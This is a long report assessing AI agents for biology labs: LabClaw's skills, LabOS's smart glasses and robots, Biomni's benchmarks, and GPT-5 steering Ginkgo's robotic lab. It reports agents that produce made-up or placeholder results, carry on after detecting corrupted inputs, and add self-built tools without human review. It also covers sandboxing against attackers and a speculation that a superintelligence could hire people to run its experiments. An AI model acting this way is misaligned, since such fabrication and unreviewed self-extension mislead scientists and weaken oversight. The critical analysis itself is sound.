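A sandbox is an isolated part of a computer where an agent can work without access to everything else. The software developer Willison (2026) agrees with another researcher that sandboxing is the only safe way to run agents that might attract an attacker. Their advice includes restricting the agent's internet access, monitoring it, and keeping personal folders and credentials out of its reach. NVIDIA offers a free package, NemoClaw, that runs agents in a sandbox, controls their network connections and manages access keys.

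Setting up a sandbox takes time, and LabClaw makes it harder than usual because its skills query dozens of online databases. The researcher has to allow each connection, or searches will fail, and has to put data files into the sandbox before the agent can use them. A sandbox also doesn't protect the online accounts that the agent can log in to, only the computer. An agent with a Benchling key can alter the freezer inventory even when the sandbox is working correctly.

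Limited permissions help with that. The Benchling skill advises granting applications only the access they need. A laboratory could give its agent a separate account that can read records but not change them, although somebody would then have to enter the agent's results by hand. It could likewise have a person approve each robot run, but it would lose some of the unattended overnight work that makes robots attractive.

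Reviewing skills before installing them mainly takes time. The median clean skill on ClawHub has about 4,000 characters of instructions. If LabClaw's 240 files are that long, they total roughly 160,000 words and would take more than ten hours to read. That is probably an underestimate, since the Benchling file is more than twice the median length. Copying only the three or four folders a project needs makes the review manageable.

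Reading a skill's instructions won't reveal what is in the software they install. According to Koc and colleagues, the most accurate test is to run the skill in a sandbox and watch what it does, but this takes a lot of resources. Automated scanning takes fewer. OpenClaw's scanning tool, listed on pkg.go.dev, combines several companies' scanners and can check files on a user's own computer. Some of the scanners need an account with an outside service, and the user still has to interpret the warnings.

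The last protection is to install a fixed version, so that later changes to a repository do not reach the laboratory unnoticed. ClawHub's *Install OpenClaw*, a review of an unrelated skill, recommends this for software fetched from GitHub. Corrections then don't arrive automatically either, but this matters little for LabClaw because the library has changed so rarely. Fixing LabClaw's version does not fix the versions of the programs that its skills install. The Biomni skill's installation command, for example, downloads the newest release of Biomni, so a careful user would have to edit that line as well.

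## LabOS: the laboratory system LabClaw was written for

LabClaw's documentation calls the library the operating layer for LabOS, a system that connects AI agents to the people and machines in a wet lab. Le Cong, a bioengineer at Stanford, and Mengdi Wang, a computer scientist at Princeton, lead the LabOS project, and their groups produced LabClaw. In LabOS, agents analyse data and plan experiments, smart glasses guide a scientist through the bench work, and a robotic arm can take over some steps.

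*LabOS* (Cong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first described the system in October 2025 and was revised that December. LabClaw came out three months later, so the paper's results are not evidence that LabClaw's skills work.

### How the agents divide the work

The agents come from STELLA, an earlier system from the same two universities. In *STELLA* (2025), Jin, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with the question of why some tumours stop responding to chemotherapy. A Manager agent breaks the question into steps. A Developer agent writes and runs code to compare gene activity in tumour samples taken before treatment and after relapse. A Critic agent objects that the result shows which genes changed but not what controls them.

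The Manager then calls a fourth agent, which creates tools. This agent builds a program that predicts how a cell responds when a gene is disturbed. The Developer uses this program to pick out one gene as the likely controller.

Two commercial AI models filled all four roles. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet ran the Developer and the tool creator, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the Manager and the Critic. The Critic therefore used a different model from the one that wrote the code but the same model that made the plan, so it was less likely to catch a wrong assumption in the plan.

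Cong and Wang's teams call the system "self-evolving". Its underlying models, Claude and Gemini, stay the same, but two collections outside them grow. The first, the Template Library, stores outlines of steps that worked. When the agents solve the chemotherapy question, for example, the system saves an outline that the Manager can reuse for a similar question. The second, the Tool Ocean, holds programs, database connections and specialised AI models, and the fourth agent adds whatever it has found or built.

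The fourth agent tests each tool before adding it, but a person does not have to review the tool. A laboratory that worries about installing skills that no one has read should also worry about an agent that collects software by itself.

The evidence that STELLA learns from experience is weak. Jin and colleagues gave it 50 biomedical questions and found that its accuracy rose from 14 to 26 percent, or from about 7 right answers to 13, as the number of trials rose from one to nine. But extra attempts can also help an agent that saves nothing from earlier ones. The paper doesn't include a nine-trial comparison with the two collections switched off, so it doesn't show how much they contributed.

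A later version of the paper, *STELLA* by Jin, Xu and colleagues, tested tool creation more directly, on 47 tasks based on recent research articles. STELLA averaged 4.01 out of 5, ahead of the biomedical agent Biomni at 3.33 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.24. However, the same team built STELLA and wrote the test, and one of the test's five scoring criteria was "tool innovation", which suits a system built to make tools.

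### Question-answering scores from 2025

Cong and colleagues also tested the LabOS agents on three sets of biomedical questions. The agents scored about 32 percent on the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. On LAB-Bench, a set of tests for biology research, they scored 61 percent on questions that require database lookups and 65 percent on questions about scientific papers. They beat the next-best systems by up to 8 percentage points.

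Those were leading results in 2025, but general-purpose models have since improved a great deal. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best score on the full exam was 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools. The comparison with LabOS is rough because the full exam covers far more than biomedicine. Still, a current model without any of LabOS's specialized components probably answers questions better than LabOS did in 2025. LabOS would presumably improve too if the team replaced its underlying models.

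None of these tests involves handling a sample. The more unusual part of LabOS is the attempt to let an AI model follow what happens at the bench.

### What the glasses do

The scientist starts with a protocol written by a person or by the agents, and the glasses display it one step at a time. A camera in the glasses streams the wearer's view to a server in the laboratory or in the cloud. The server receives clips of 5 to 10 seconds and analyses four frames per second, so it judges each clip from 20 to 40 still images.

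A vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text, compares the clip with the protocol. It then sends a short message that the glasses show or read aloud, such as the next instruction or a warning about a missed step. The wearer can reply by voice or gesture. The glasses weigh less than 85 grams and run for at least two hours on a battery worn around the neck.

Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* described a display that flashes a warning when the wearer reaches for the wrong tube, in time to prevent the mistake. This may be optimistic for quick movements, because squeezing a drop into a tube takes a second or two, and the drop is already in by the time the server has received and analysed a clip. The design seems better suited to slower errors, such as incubating a sample for too long. But even a late warning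 can save work, since the scientist can throw away one tube immediately instead of discovering the problem a week later.

LabOS also keeps a time-stamped record of the session. The team can use it to document an experiment, look for the cause of a failure, or train people and AI models. LabOS can build a three-dimensional model of the laboratory from the same video, for replaying and simulating the work.

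### LabSuperVision: testing whether AI can follow an experiment

The team created a benchmark called LabSuperVision to test how well existing models interpreted laboratory video. Seven researchers wore cameras or smart glasses during real experiments and recorded more than 200 sessions. Most lasted 2 to 10 minutes, and the longest lasted 45. Five experts marked when each step began and ended, and labelled errors such as a break in sterile technique or a wrong waiting time.

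The benchmark has two tasks. In one, a model watches a video and writes out the procedure step by step. In the other, it looks for mistakes and departures from the reference protocol. Human experts scored the answers from 0 to 5, and GPT-5 scored them separately by the same rules.

General-purpose models did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the four at describing the procedure, scoring 2.86 out of 5, and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason-1 scored 2.24. Leading models, including Gemini and GPT-4o, scored only about 2 on finding mistakes. A guide that recognised the general activity but missed the errors would be little help to a scientist.

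The team therefore trained its own model, LabOS-VLM. They started with Qwen-VL, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on laboratory videos paired with correct descriptions. In a second stage, the model produced several answers to the same prompt, and an automatic scoring rule rewarded those with greater accuracy, detail and attention to safety. The largest version detected errors with over 90 percent accuracy in videos the team had kept out of training. It also outperformed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on every measure the team used.

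This is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to other laboratories. The team used 80 percent of its videos for training, 10 percent for adjusting the model and 10 percent for the final test, which for LabSuperVision is only about 20 sessions. The training and test sessions came from the same seven people, so the model had probably been trained on footage of their benches, equipment and habits, whereas the models it was compared with had not. A fairer test for a prospective user would use video from a laboratory that contributed nothing to the training.

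An accuracy figure also combines missed errors with false alarms, and false alarms matter because the system checks so often. At one clip every 10 seconds, a model that misjudged only 1 percent of clips would do so nearly four times an hour. A scientist who gets too many needless warnings will start to ignore them.

The team also tried the model on new videos of gene-editing work. It distinguished correct from incorrect handling and identified the operator's errors on two issues. The result is encouraging, but two issues are too few to estimate how often the model would fail.

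### The robotic arm and LabWorld

Cong and colleagues call the robotic arm a proof of concept. It can shake tubes, handle 96-well plates, and move tubes on and off an incubator or shaker while the scientist does something else. The paper shows the arm performing these tasks on video but gives no success rate. That rate matters because an arm that dropped one plate in twenty would need somebody watching it.

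In the later version of the STELLA paper, Jin and colleagues tested simulated robots on long laboratory tasks. They divided the tasks into short ones, had software monitor each, and gave the robot ways to recover from failures. With one robot-control model, the success rate rose from 17 to 82 percent. But simulations leave out practical problems such as spills and misplaced tubes.

*LabVLA*, a June 2026 study of AI models that control laboratory robots, suggests that the field was still at an early stage. It sets out four levels of competence. An "Apprentice" can perform single actions such as pressing a button or picking up a container, while a "Scientist" changes the procedure in response to what it measures. The study's robot model could complete several fixed procedures in simulation, but its developers said that several gaps remained before it could be used in a real laboratory.

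Cong and Wang have since started LabWorld, a project to teach robots skills in a similar order. According to LabWorld's website, the robots first learn basic actions such as grasping and dispensing, then learn to operate instruments such as centrifuges, and finally learn to carry out entire biological protocols. The contributors include Yingcheng Wu and Jinglin Jian, two of the three people who put LabClaw together. The site describes LabWorld as a "full-stack biology execution engine" but gives no results. If the project succeeds, robots would take over the part of LabOS that now depends most on people.

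### The immunotherapy study

The main scientific demonstration of LabOS concerned natural killer cells, immune cells that can destroy tumours. Some tumour cells survive their attack, and drug developers want to know which genes help them survive.

In an earlier screen, Cong's laboratory had switched on different genes in melanoma cells and compared cells exposed to natural killer cells with cells that were not. The team gave the results to LabOS and asked which genes affected resistance. The agents repeatedly re-ranked the candidates using what is known about gene functions, and CEACAM6 rose from a low position to the top. They also checked public data on cancer patients for a link between the gene's activity and survival.

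Researchers then switched on CEACAM6 alone in melanoma cells. These cells resisted natural killer cells significantly better than the comparison cells did, so the agents' choice was reasonable.

It is harder to tell whether the agents chose better than a biologist would have. To find out, the team would need to test several of the agents' top genes alongside several chosen by people, without knowing which were which. The abstract of the laboratory's own paper on its screening work, *Surfaceome CRISPR activation screening uncovers ligands regulating tumor sensitivity to NK cell killing* (2026), highlights four other genes and does not mention CEACAM6, so the agents' top choice was apparently not the finding the human scientists most wanted to report. Both analyses could still be right, since many genes may affect resistance.

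The experiment is also several steps away from a treatment. A drug would have to block CEACAM6, whereas the researchers switched it on. A STELLA study of leukaemia came closer to testing a treatment. The agents suggested that the gene BTN3A1 holds natural killer cells back, and researchers removed it from some of these cells. Jin and colleagues report that the altered cells killed more cancer cells in all four leukaemia cell lines tested.

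The teams describe other successes. LabOS proposed a gene that affects whether cells fuse together, and researchers confirmed that fusion fell when they reduced the gene's activity. STELLA guided two rounds of changes to a plant enzyme, and one variant more than doubled the yield of its product. The papers do not report how many suggestions failed, so a reader cannot work out how reliable the suggestions are.

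This gap is common. Marinka Zitnik, whose Harvard laboratory made many of the tools that LabClaw's skills cover, reviewed the field in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (August 2026). She acknowledged that laboratories had confirmed several findings by AI systems, but she called the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal".

### Training people with the glasses

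To test CEACAM6, the researchers had to make melanoma cells produce more of its protein. This takes practice, because small differences in timing or the condition of the cells can spoil the result. The team also used the experiment to test LabOS as a tutor. Experienced scientists first did the experiment wearing the glasses while LabOS recorded them. Junior scientists then did it with guidance from the glasses and reached over 80 percent efficiency.

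According to Scientific American, the junior scientists had trained with LabOS for one week, and their results were almost indistinguishable from those of experts. "I couldn't tell the difference as a professor," Cong told the magazine.

The result is impressive if it holds up, but Cong and colleagues do not report how many junior scientists took part. They also did not compare the participants with similar trainees who spent the week learning from a person or from ordinary written instructions, who might have done well too. Cong had helped to invent the system he was judging.

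The stem-cell study is more a demonstration than an experiment. Two researchers wore the glasses while working on separate projects. In the first, which involved disabling a gene, LabOS tracked the steps, gave guidance and could flag problems such as poor sterile technique. In the second, it recorded an experienced researcher so that a novice could learn from the recording. The paper uses the reference protocol as its standard of comparison and does not report whether stem-cell experiments succeed more often with the glasses than without them.

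Scientific American quoted one scientist from outside the project, Kourosh Darvish of the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium. Darvish called the work "a promising direction" but said the field needs shared standards for evaluating such systems.

Other groups have begun to build tests that could contribute to those standards. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested how well 33 AI models reason about laboratory safety. *LabInstruct* (2026) covers a task related to tutoring, generating instructional videos for laboratory procedures. It found in October 2026 that eight leading video models often produced realistic scenes but left out required actions, put them in the wrong order or made them hard to see. Making a video is different from watching one, so the finding doesn't apply directly to LabOS, but it suggests that AI models can depict an experiment realistically and still get the procedure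 wrong.

### A prototype with commercial partners

Stanford offers to license the technology to companies. Its listing, *Multi-modal AI Laboratory Intelligence Platform for Experiment Capture, Analysis, And Automation*, gives the stage of development as "Lab Prototype", which fits the published evidence. Scientific American described early pilot tests in Cong's and Wang's own laboratories, and no independent laboratory seems to have published results with the system.

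The publicity for LabOS contains stronger claims. VITURE supplies the glasses, which it sells to consumers mostly for entertainment. In *Proudly Collaborating with NVIDIA and Stanford*, the company quoted Cong as saying that LabOS can train an expert scientist "not months, but within days", and can cut costs from millions of dollars to a few thousand. The same page links to a shop that sells the glasses used in the project. Cong's claim goes well beyond the one-week result, which concerned a single procedure. Experts must also learn to choose experiments and to recognise when a result makes no sense.

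NVIDIA, another partner, featured the project on its website. Scientific American reported that NVIDIA's vision-language models power LabOS, but according to the December paper, the team built its model on Qwen-VL. The team may have changed models or use more than one. A laboratory considering LabOS would need to ask which model it would get, because the accuracy figures apply only to the one in the paper.

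Wang gave a keynote on LabOS at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2025, and LabOS was the subject of another at ICML in July 2026. The ICML abstract closely follows the 2025 paper's, but adds robots to the description and materials science to the applications. At an ICML workshop that month, Wang moderated a panel on how to define and verify "breakthroughs" by AI scientists, according to AI4Science's *Schedule* (2026). The team has also adapted LabOS for surgeons, under the name MedOS.

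### How autonomous is LabOS?

Scripps AI Enablement's *LabOS*, an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems, rates LabOS "semi-autonomous". Answering the four questions of autonomy gives a more detailed assessment.

| Study | Who set the goal | Who planned the steps | Who did the physical work | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunotherapy target | Researchers | Researchers planned the screen, agents the analysis | Researchers | Agents checked the analysis, researchers tested the gene |
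| Cell fusion | Researchers | Agents chose the gene, researchers tested it | Researchers | Researchers |
| Stem cells | Researchers | Researchers, using a reference protocol | Researchers wearing the glasses | Vision model during the work, and researchers |

LabOS has the most autonomy in data analysis, where its agents can plan, write code, criticise their own work and build new tools without a person stepping in. In the wet lab, people do nearly all the work while the AI watches them, and the arm handles only a few repetitive steps.

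The third column may make human control seem greater than it is. A researcher who follows instructions on a display does the physical work but may make few of the decisions. In the published studies, the researchers understood the experiments and could have rejected the instructions from the glasses, which a beginner could do only in principle.

### Fewer mistakes, or less need for training?

One reason to give scientists guidance is that experiments often go wrong. Scientific American cited a 2016 survey by the journal *Nature*, in which more than 70 percent of researchers said they had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. Bad statistics and pressure to publish explain some of these failures, and the survey figure does not show how many were due to mistakes at the bench. But Cong and colleagues plausibly argue that written protocols leave out much of what experienced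 scientists know. A recording of an expert can preserve some of this after the expert leaves the laboratory.

The worry is that this same knowledge has helped to keep untrained people from doing dangerous work. Soon after the first LabOS paper appeared, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, speculated in *Import AI 433* (Clark, 2025) that such software might one day let a superintelligence run its own laboratory, paying people to do experiments that they "may only dimly understand". Even without a superintelligence, someone can follow good instructions to the end without understanding what the experiment is for or what could go wrong.

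The one-week training result bears on both arguments. If the glasses can replace months of practice, they can do so for people with bad intentions as well as good ones. But the result is not enough to support either argument. The trainees were scientists working in a well-equipped laboratory with experts nearby, one of whom had recorded the experiment for them. The LabOS team did not test an untrained person working alone, who would have none of these advantages.

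Guidance could also prevent many small errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch, because the beginners who gain most from the glasses are the least able to check them. A beginner will probably follow a wrong warning from the vision model that an experienced scientist would probably ignore. A beginner is also more likely to assume nothing is wrong when the model misses a problem.

The session record offers some protection against accidents and misuse because a supervisor can review it. However, LabOS can run on a laboratory's own server, so this works only if the laboratory has someone other than the wearer review the record. The training rewards for "safety compliance" seem to concern how people carry out a procedure, and the paper describes no check on which procedures they may ask for help with. A laboratory could add one by restricting the glasses to protocols that its safety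 officer has approved. That would be easy in a teaching laboratory that repeats the same dozen experiments every year, but more of a burden in a research group that changes its protocols every week.

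## Biomni: how reliable an autonomous biomedical agent has proved

One of LabClaw's skills can start Biomni, a Stanford agent that does the kind of dry-lab research the rest of the library is mostly meant to support. Unlike LabClaw, Biomni has published test results.

Kexin Huang, then a doctoral student, and the computer scientist Jure Leskovec led the Biomni project. The preprint *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first described the agent in June 2025, and the journal *Science* published a paper on it in July 2026. Le Cong and Mengdi Wang, whose groups later produced LabClaw, are among the authors. More than 15,000 scientists gave Biomni 100,000 tasks in its first nine months, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026). Huang now runs Phylo, a company that offers a hosted version called Biomni Lab. Biomni's code is still open source.

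### How Biomni works

To find out which tools biologists need, Huang's team had a language model read the 100 newest papers in each of the 25 subject categories on bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before peer review. The model listed the tasks, software and databases in each paper. That makes 2,500 papers, though the preprint's abstract mentions tens of thousands. The team then kept the fields closest to drug discovery and medicine, narrowed the list to about 1,900 recurring tasks, and dropped duplicates and anything that a few lines of code could do.

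Scientists and coding agents together built tools for the remaining specialised tasks, and the team added each tool only after it passed a test. Biomni ended up with 150 of these tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns the field from recent papers may miss older methods that still matter.

Biomni first uses a language model to pick the few tools likely to be relevant to a question, because descriptions of all its tools would take up too much space. It then writes a numbered plan, writes code for a step, runs it, reads the output and revises the plan if necessary. If a program stops because it refers to a column by the wrong name, Biomni can correct the name and try again, but when a mistake produces no error message, nothing prompts a correction. Tasks in the preprint took an average of 6 to 24 steps, depending on their type.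 The scientist can read the plan, watch the steps and intervene at any point.

### Test scores

The first three rows of this table come from the 2025 preprint and the last three from Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026). Biomni's developers ran all six tests.

| Test | Size | Biomni | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, looking up facts in databases | 315 questions, shared with the next row | 74.4% | Human experts 74.7%, a general coding agent 40.8% |
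| LAB-Bench, DNA and protein sequences | See above | 81.9% | Human experts 78.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biomedical questions | 52 questions | 17.3% | Coding agent 12.8%, language model alone 6.0% |
| BixBench, analysing real datasets | Full benchmark | 52.2% | Edison Analysis 42.4%, Claude Code 39.5% |
| BixBench, after Phylo's corrections | 50 questions | 88.7% | Edison Analysis 78.0%, Claude Code 65.3% |
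| BiomniBench, early version | 15 tasks | 65.0 out of 100 | Senior scientists 68.5, junior scientists 48.5 |

The apparently human-level results on LAB-Bench come from multiple-choice questions, and the team used only an eighth of the benchmark to save money. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. A month after the Biomni preprint, Jin and colleagues reported that STELLA, the system behind LabOS, scored 54 percent on the database questions, and described this as state of the art. Biomni's team had already reported a score 20 points higher, on its own selection of questions.

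Biomni correctly answered nine of 52 questions (17.3 percent) from Humanity's Last Exam, compared with about three for the language model alone. Newer models do far better on the full exam, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

Huang and colleagues also tested Biomni on eight tasks that were more realistic, such as diagnosing a rare disease, labelling cell types and finding a new use for an existing drug. Biomni beat the language model alone by an average of 402 percent, partly because the model scored close to zero on some tasks, where even a small gain is a large percentage increase. A more useful comparison is with a coding agent that could also run programs, which Biomni beat by 43 percent.

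The *Science* paper covers more than 400 tasks. According to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, Biomni matched senior scientists at diagnosing rare diseases, identifying disease-causing genes and repurposing drugs, and completed analyses in minutes rather than the usual hours.

BixBench is closer to everyday research, and Biomni Lab answered only about half of its questions correctly. Phylo looked into the failures and found that some questions were too vague to have a single answer and that some of the official answers were wrong. In at least one case, whoever prepared the official answer had made a silent mistake, running a statistical program on data that had already gone through an adjustment the program makes itself.

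Phylo and several outside experts then removed or corrected faulty questions to produce the set of 50, and every agent's score rose sharply. Phylo had an obvious conflict of interest, because it edited a test on which its own agent, Biomni Lab, came first. But it published its changes, so anyone can check them, and Biomni Lab also came first on the uncorrected version.

For the early version of BiomniBench, Phylo scored each stage of an analysis as well as the final answer. Senior scientists from large drug companies scored 3.5 points higher than Biomni Lab. With 15 tasks, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

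### Case studies and the wet-lab check

In one case study, a researcher gave Biomni 458 spreadsheets from 30 people who had worn glucose sensors and asked it to look for patterns in body temperature. Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026) reported that a job like this took Biomni 40 minutes, and that Leskovec estimated a person would need at least 60 hours. The comparison doesn't seem to include the time a scientist would need to check Biomni's work.

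Another researcher asked Biomni to use published data on about 336,000 cells to find which genes control the development of the human skeleton. Biomni finished a ten-stage analysis in just over five hours, fixing several coding problems itself. It recovered some relationships biologists already knew about, which is reassuring, and highlighted three other genes as unexpectedly active.

The team traced Biomni's code by hand to make sure the model had drawn its findings from the data and not invented them. This check could not show whether the findings were new. A figure caption in the preprint states that none of the three genes had previously been associated with skeletal development, but the main text calls one of them, PBX1, "a well-established skeletal regulator". The preprint reports no laboratory experiment on any of the three.

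The only wet-lab check in the preprint involved cloning, the routine job of inserting a piece of DNA into a larger ring of DNA that bacteria can copy. Huang and colleagues first compared Biomni's written cloning plans with those of a master's-level trainee and a postdoctoral researcher with more than five years' experience. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each plan rated Biomni's about level with the postdoctoral researcher's and well above the trainee's. The preprint gives the number of tasks as 10 in one place and 20 in another.

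A scientist then carried out one of Biomni's plans exactly as written, doing all of the bench work. Bacteria grew on the plate by the next day, and sequencing showed that both colonies tested contained the intended DNA. Biomni had planned the experiment correctly, but epocrates notes that the authors describe this as a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often Biomni's plans work.

### How a small error can pass unnoticed

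The glucose-sensor study contains a harmless error that nobody seems to have caught. The sensors also recorded temperature. Biomni used rises in glucose to work out when people had eaten, compared temperatures before and after each meal, and found an average increase of 2.19°C. The preprint lists this among Biomni's findings as a rise in core body temperature, but according to its methods section, the sensors measured skin temperature.

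Skin can warm by several degrees when someone puts on a jumper or comes in from the cold. Core temperature normally stays close to 37°C, so a rise of 2.19°C after an ordinary lunch would be a fever. The largest increase was 15.56°C, which would put core temperature above 52°C, and nobody could survive that. Such a rise is odd even for skin, and might mean that a sensor had come loose or started out cold.

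If all 30 people count equally, leaving out the person with the largest increase lowers the average from 2.19°C to about 1.73°C. The median, which a single extreme value hardly changes, was 1.10°C.

None of this would make a program fail, because the code can still subtract one number from another and draw a chart. The problem also becomes harder to see at each stage. An impossible value is easy to spot in a table, less obvious as a dot at the edge of a chart, and invisible in an average. In the report, it is part of a fluent sentence about how people respond to food. A biologist could catch it by asking whether a 15-degree rise is possible, and a line of code could flag any change above 3 degrees, but someone has to think of making these checks.

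A finding can also go wrong when the data are sound but too few. Biomni analysed 227 nights of sleep data from ten people, or about three nights per person for each day of the week. It reported that people slept most efficiently on Wednesdays and least efficiently on Sundays, and the preprint suggests stress about Monday as a possible reason.

### What Biomni's makers warn about

Phylo writes that "failures are silent" because bad software usually crashes, whereas a flawed biological analysis "keeps moving" and can mislead a project for months. It found that agents confused genes that had become more active with those that had become less active, which could lead a scientist to the opposite of the right conclusion. Huang and colleagues add that Biomni struggles with clinical judgement, original experimental reasoning and deeper biological thinking.

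According to epocrates, the *Science* paper warns that Biomni can produce plausible but wrong outputs and advises that a scientist verify them. Biomni makes verification easier by keeping its code, intermediate files and citations. But checking the code takes some of the expertise that Biomni is supposed to make unnecessary.

The full version of Phylo's benchmark, *BiomniBench*, came out in May 2026 with 100 tasks based on published papers. Agents reliably supported their claims with real sources but consistently fell short in choosing methods and interpreting results, so good citations are not much reassurance that an agent's analysis is sound.

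### Agents and biological databases

An analysis can go wrong before it starts if the agent collects the wrong data. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, described a test of how well agents retrieve records from a public database of virus sequences. Ferdous Nasri of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany coordinated the research. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, provided the computing credits.

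The team wrote 120 realistic requests, worked out the correct number of records for each by hand, and gave every request to each system three times. The six systems, which included Biomni, averaged between 16.9 and 91.3 percent accuracy. Newer models did much better than older ones. Luebbert argues that even 91 percent is too low for this job because a few missing records can change the conclusion.

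In three runs with identical instructions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 records when it should have returned 266. The researchers then used each set to estimate when a past outbreak had begun. Manually collected records gave January 2014, in line with earlier studies. One of the smaller sets gave 1922, an obvious error, while the set of 106 gave the plausible but incorrect date of April 2014.

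Much of the trouble comes from the database. An experienced user can select the right records with a few clicks on its website, but programs can't use some of the website's filters. An agent may have to combine several services, download far more than it needs and sort the results itself. Agents often stopped partway through long lists or misapplied a filter, and they did worse when a request had more than three or four conditions.

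The team's solution was an ordinary program, gget virus, that carries out the whole retrieval the same way every time. With it, every agent scored above 90 percent, the best reached 99.7 percent, and the differences between repeated attempts almost disappeared. The team designed both the test and the program, so the test may suit the program unusually well. Luebbert expects that agents may soon manage without such help. Even then, a fixed program would be cheaper and easier to check than an agent that invents a new method for every request.

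### Tests of other agents

Two other groups have tested agents on whole analyses. Neither included Biomni, but their results suggest that its weaknesses are common.

In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten standard analyses. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, completed every step. When the researchers deliberately damaged some of the input files, an agent running GPT-5.2 failed to detect the damage in three of the ten tasks. In at least four of the other seven, it detected the damage but carried on anyway. In a family study of an inherited disease, the sample information was scrambled and did not match the instructions, but the agent went ahead and produced a wrong answer.

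The same agent also gave different results when it repeated a task on undamaged data. On average, the lists of genes, species or other items from two attempts had an overlap of 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of this variation is legitimate, since biologists also disagree about methods, but a scientist who runs an analysis only once won't see that the results vary.

In August, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *BixBench3*. They gave 13 models the raw data and methods from 20 published studies and asked them to reproduce 138 results, such as tables of gene activity. The best model, GPT 5.6 Sol, reproduced 48 percent of them closely enough to preserve their biological meaning. Models did worse on results that depended on three or more steps of analysis, perhaps because early errors build up. They averaged only 10 percent on the studies with the most data.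 Some failed runs contained made-up or placeholder results.

Koch and colleagues work for Edison Scientific, which makes a competitor to Biomni, and a few low scores reflect badly formatted files rather than bad science. More capable models have also come out since August. On the other hand, the agents were told which methods to use in the test, and BiomniBench found that agents were weak at choosing methods. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), which tested agents on genetic data from disease monitoring, found similar problems. Its agents nearly always picked the right tools but often used them with the wrong settings or reference data. Sometimes they did the analysis correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

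### What this means for LabClaw

These results are a further reason not to assume that a finished LabClaw analysis is correct. LabClaw's skills could help with some of the common errors, for example by telling an agent which threshold to start from or warning it about a confusing database field. However, most of the database skills are instructions, so the agent still has to write and run its own search each time. Luebbert's results suggest that a fixed retrieval program would help more.

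LabClaw's Biomni skill is also out of date. It recommends running Biomni on Claude Sonnet 4, the model that gave three different answers to the same database request. A user can choose a newer model, but would have to know that the recommendation is outdated.

Biomni's scores can't be used as LabClaw's. In BiomniBench, changing the software around a model affected scores more than moving to the next generation of the model did. An OpenClaw agent with LabClaw has different software and instructions from any system in these tests, and possibly a different model, so it could do better than Biomni or considerably worse.

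Somebody could find out fairly cheaply by running the same model on the same tasks with and without LabClaw. BixBench3 runs cost an average of $43 per task, so running one model on all 20 tasks twice would cost about $1,700. As a simpler test, a laboratory could give its agent an old dataset that its staff already understand, with one impossible temperature added, and see whether the agent mentions it.

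## Company models directing experiments: OpenAI with Ginkgo, and Anthropic

The only wet-lab check in Biomni's preprint was a cloning plan that a scientist carried out by hand. OpenAI has gone much further by connecting a model to a robotic laboratory. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud laboratory in Boston, reported that GPT-5 had designed 36,000 mixtures for making a protein, the best of which cut the cost by 40 percent. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had its own biology laboratory and that its Claude agents had found what it called a novel enzyme system.

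### How GPT-5 searched for a cheaper recipe

Biologists usually make a protein by putting the DNA that encodes it into living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they instead break cells open and mix the contents, called lysate, with the DNA, salts, sugars and other chemicals. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the method lets scientists test ideas quickly, but the ingredients are expensive and affect one another in ways that are hard to predict.

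OpenAI and Ginkgo set GPT-5 the goal of making one protein at the lowest cost per gram. They chose a standard test protein that glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from the mixture's brightness. The 36,000 designs were therefore different recipes for the same experiment.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a loop that ran six times in six months. GPT-5 wrote recipes for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells, with each recipe in four wells. A validation program rejected any plate that the robots could not run, for example because it called for an unavailable chemical. Ginkgo's software turned the remaining designs into instructions for the machines, which mixed the ingredients, usually incubated them for 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote its conclusions in a notebook and designed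 the next batch.

In the first round, GPT-5 had no data and relied on its training. Its notebook recorded that the yields of supposedly identical wells varied by more than 40 percent. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some that the dispenser handled badly and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation fell to 17 percent.

GPT-5 also proposed chemicals that were not on its list. It had noted that ready-made building blocks of RNA accounted for much of the cost, and it suggested cheaper substances that the lysate might convert into them. The team bought the ones it could find for sale, and only afterwards showed GPT-5 a paper by Olsen and colleagues, who had already cut costs in a similar way. That paper appeared six days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model is unlikely to have learned the idea from it, though it may have drawn on older research.

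The results improved sharply in the fourth round. By then the team had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software, fuller measurements and the Olsen paper. But Ginkgo's staff had also just switched to a different DNA design and improved the way they prepared the lysate, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

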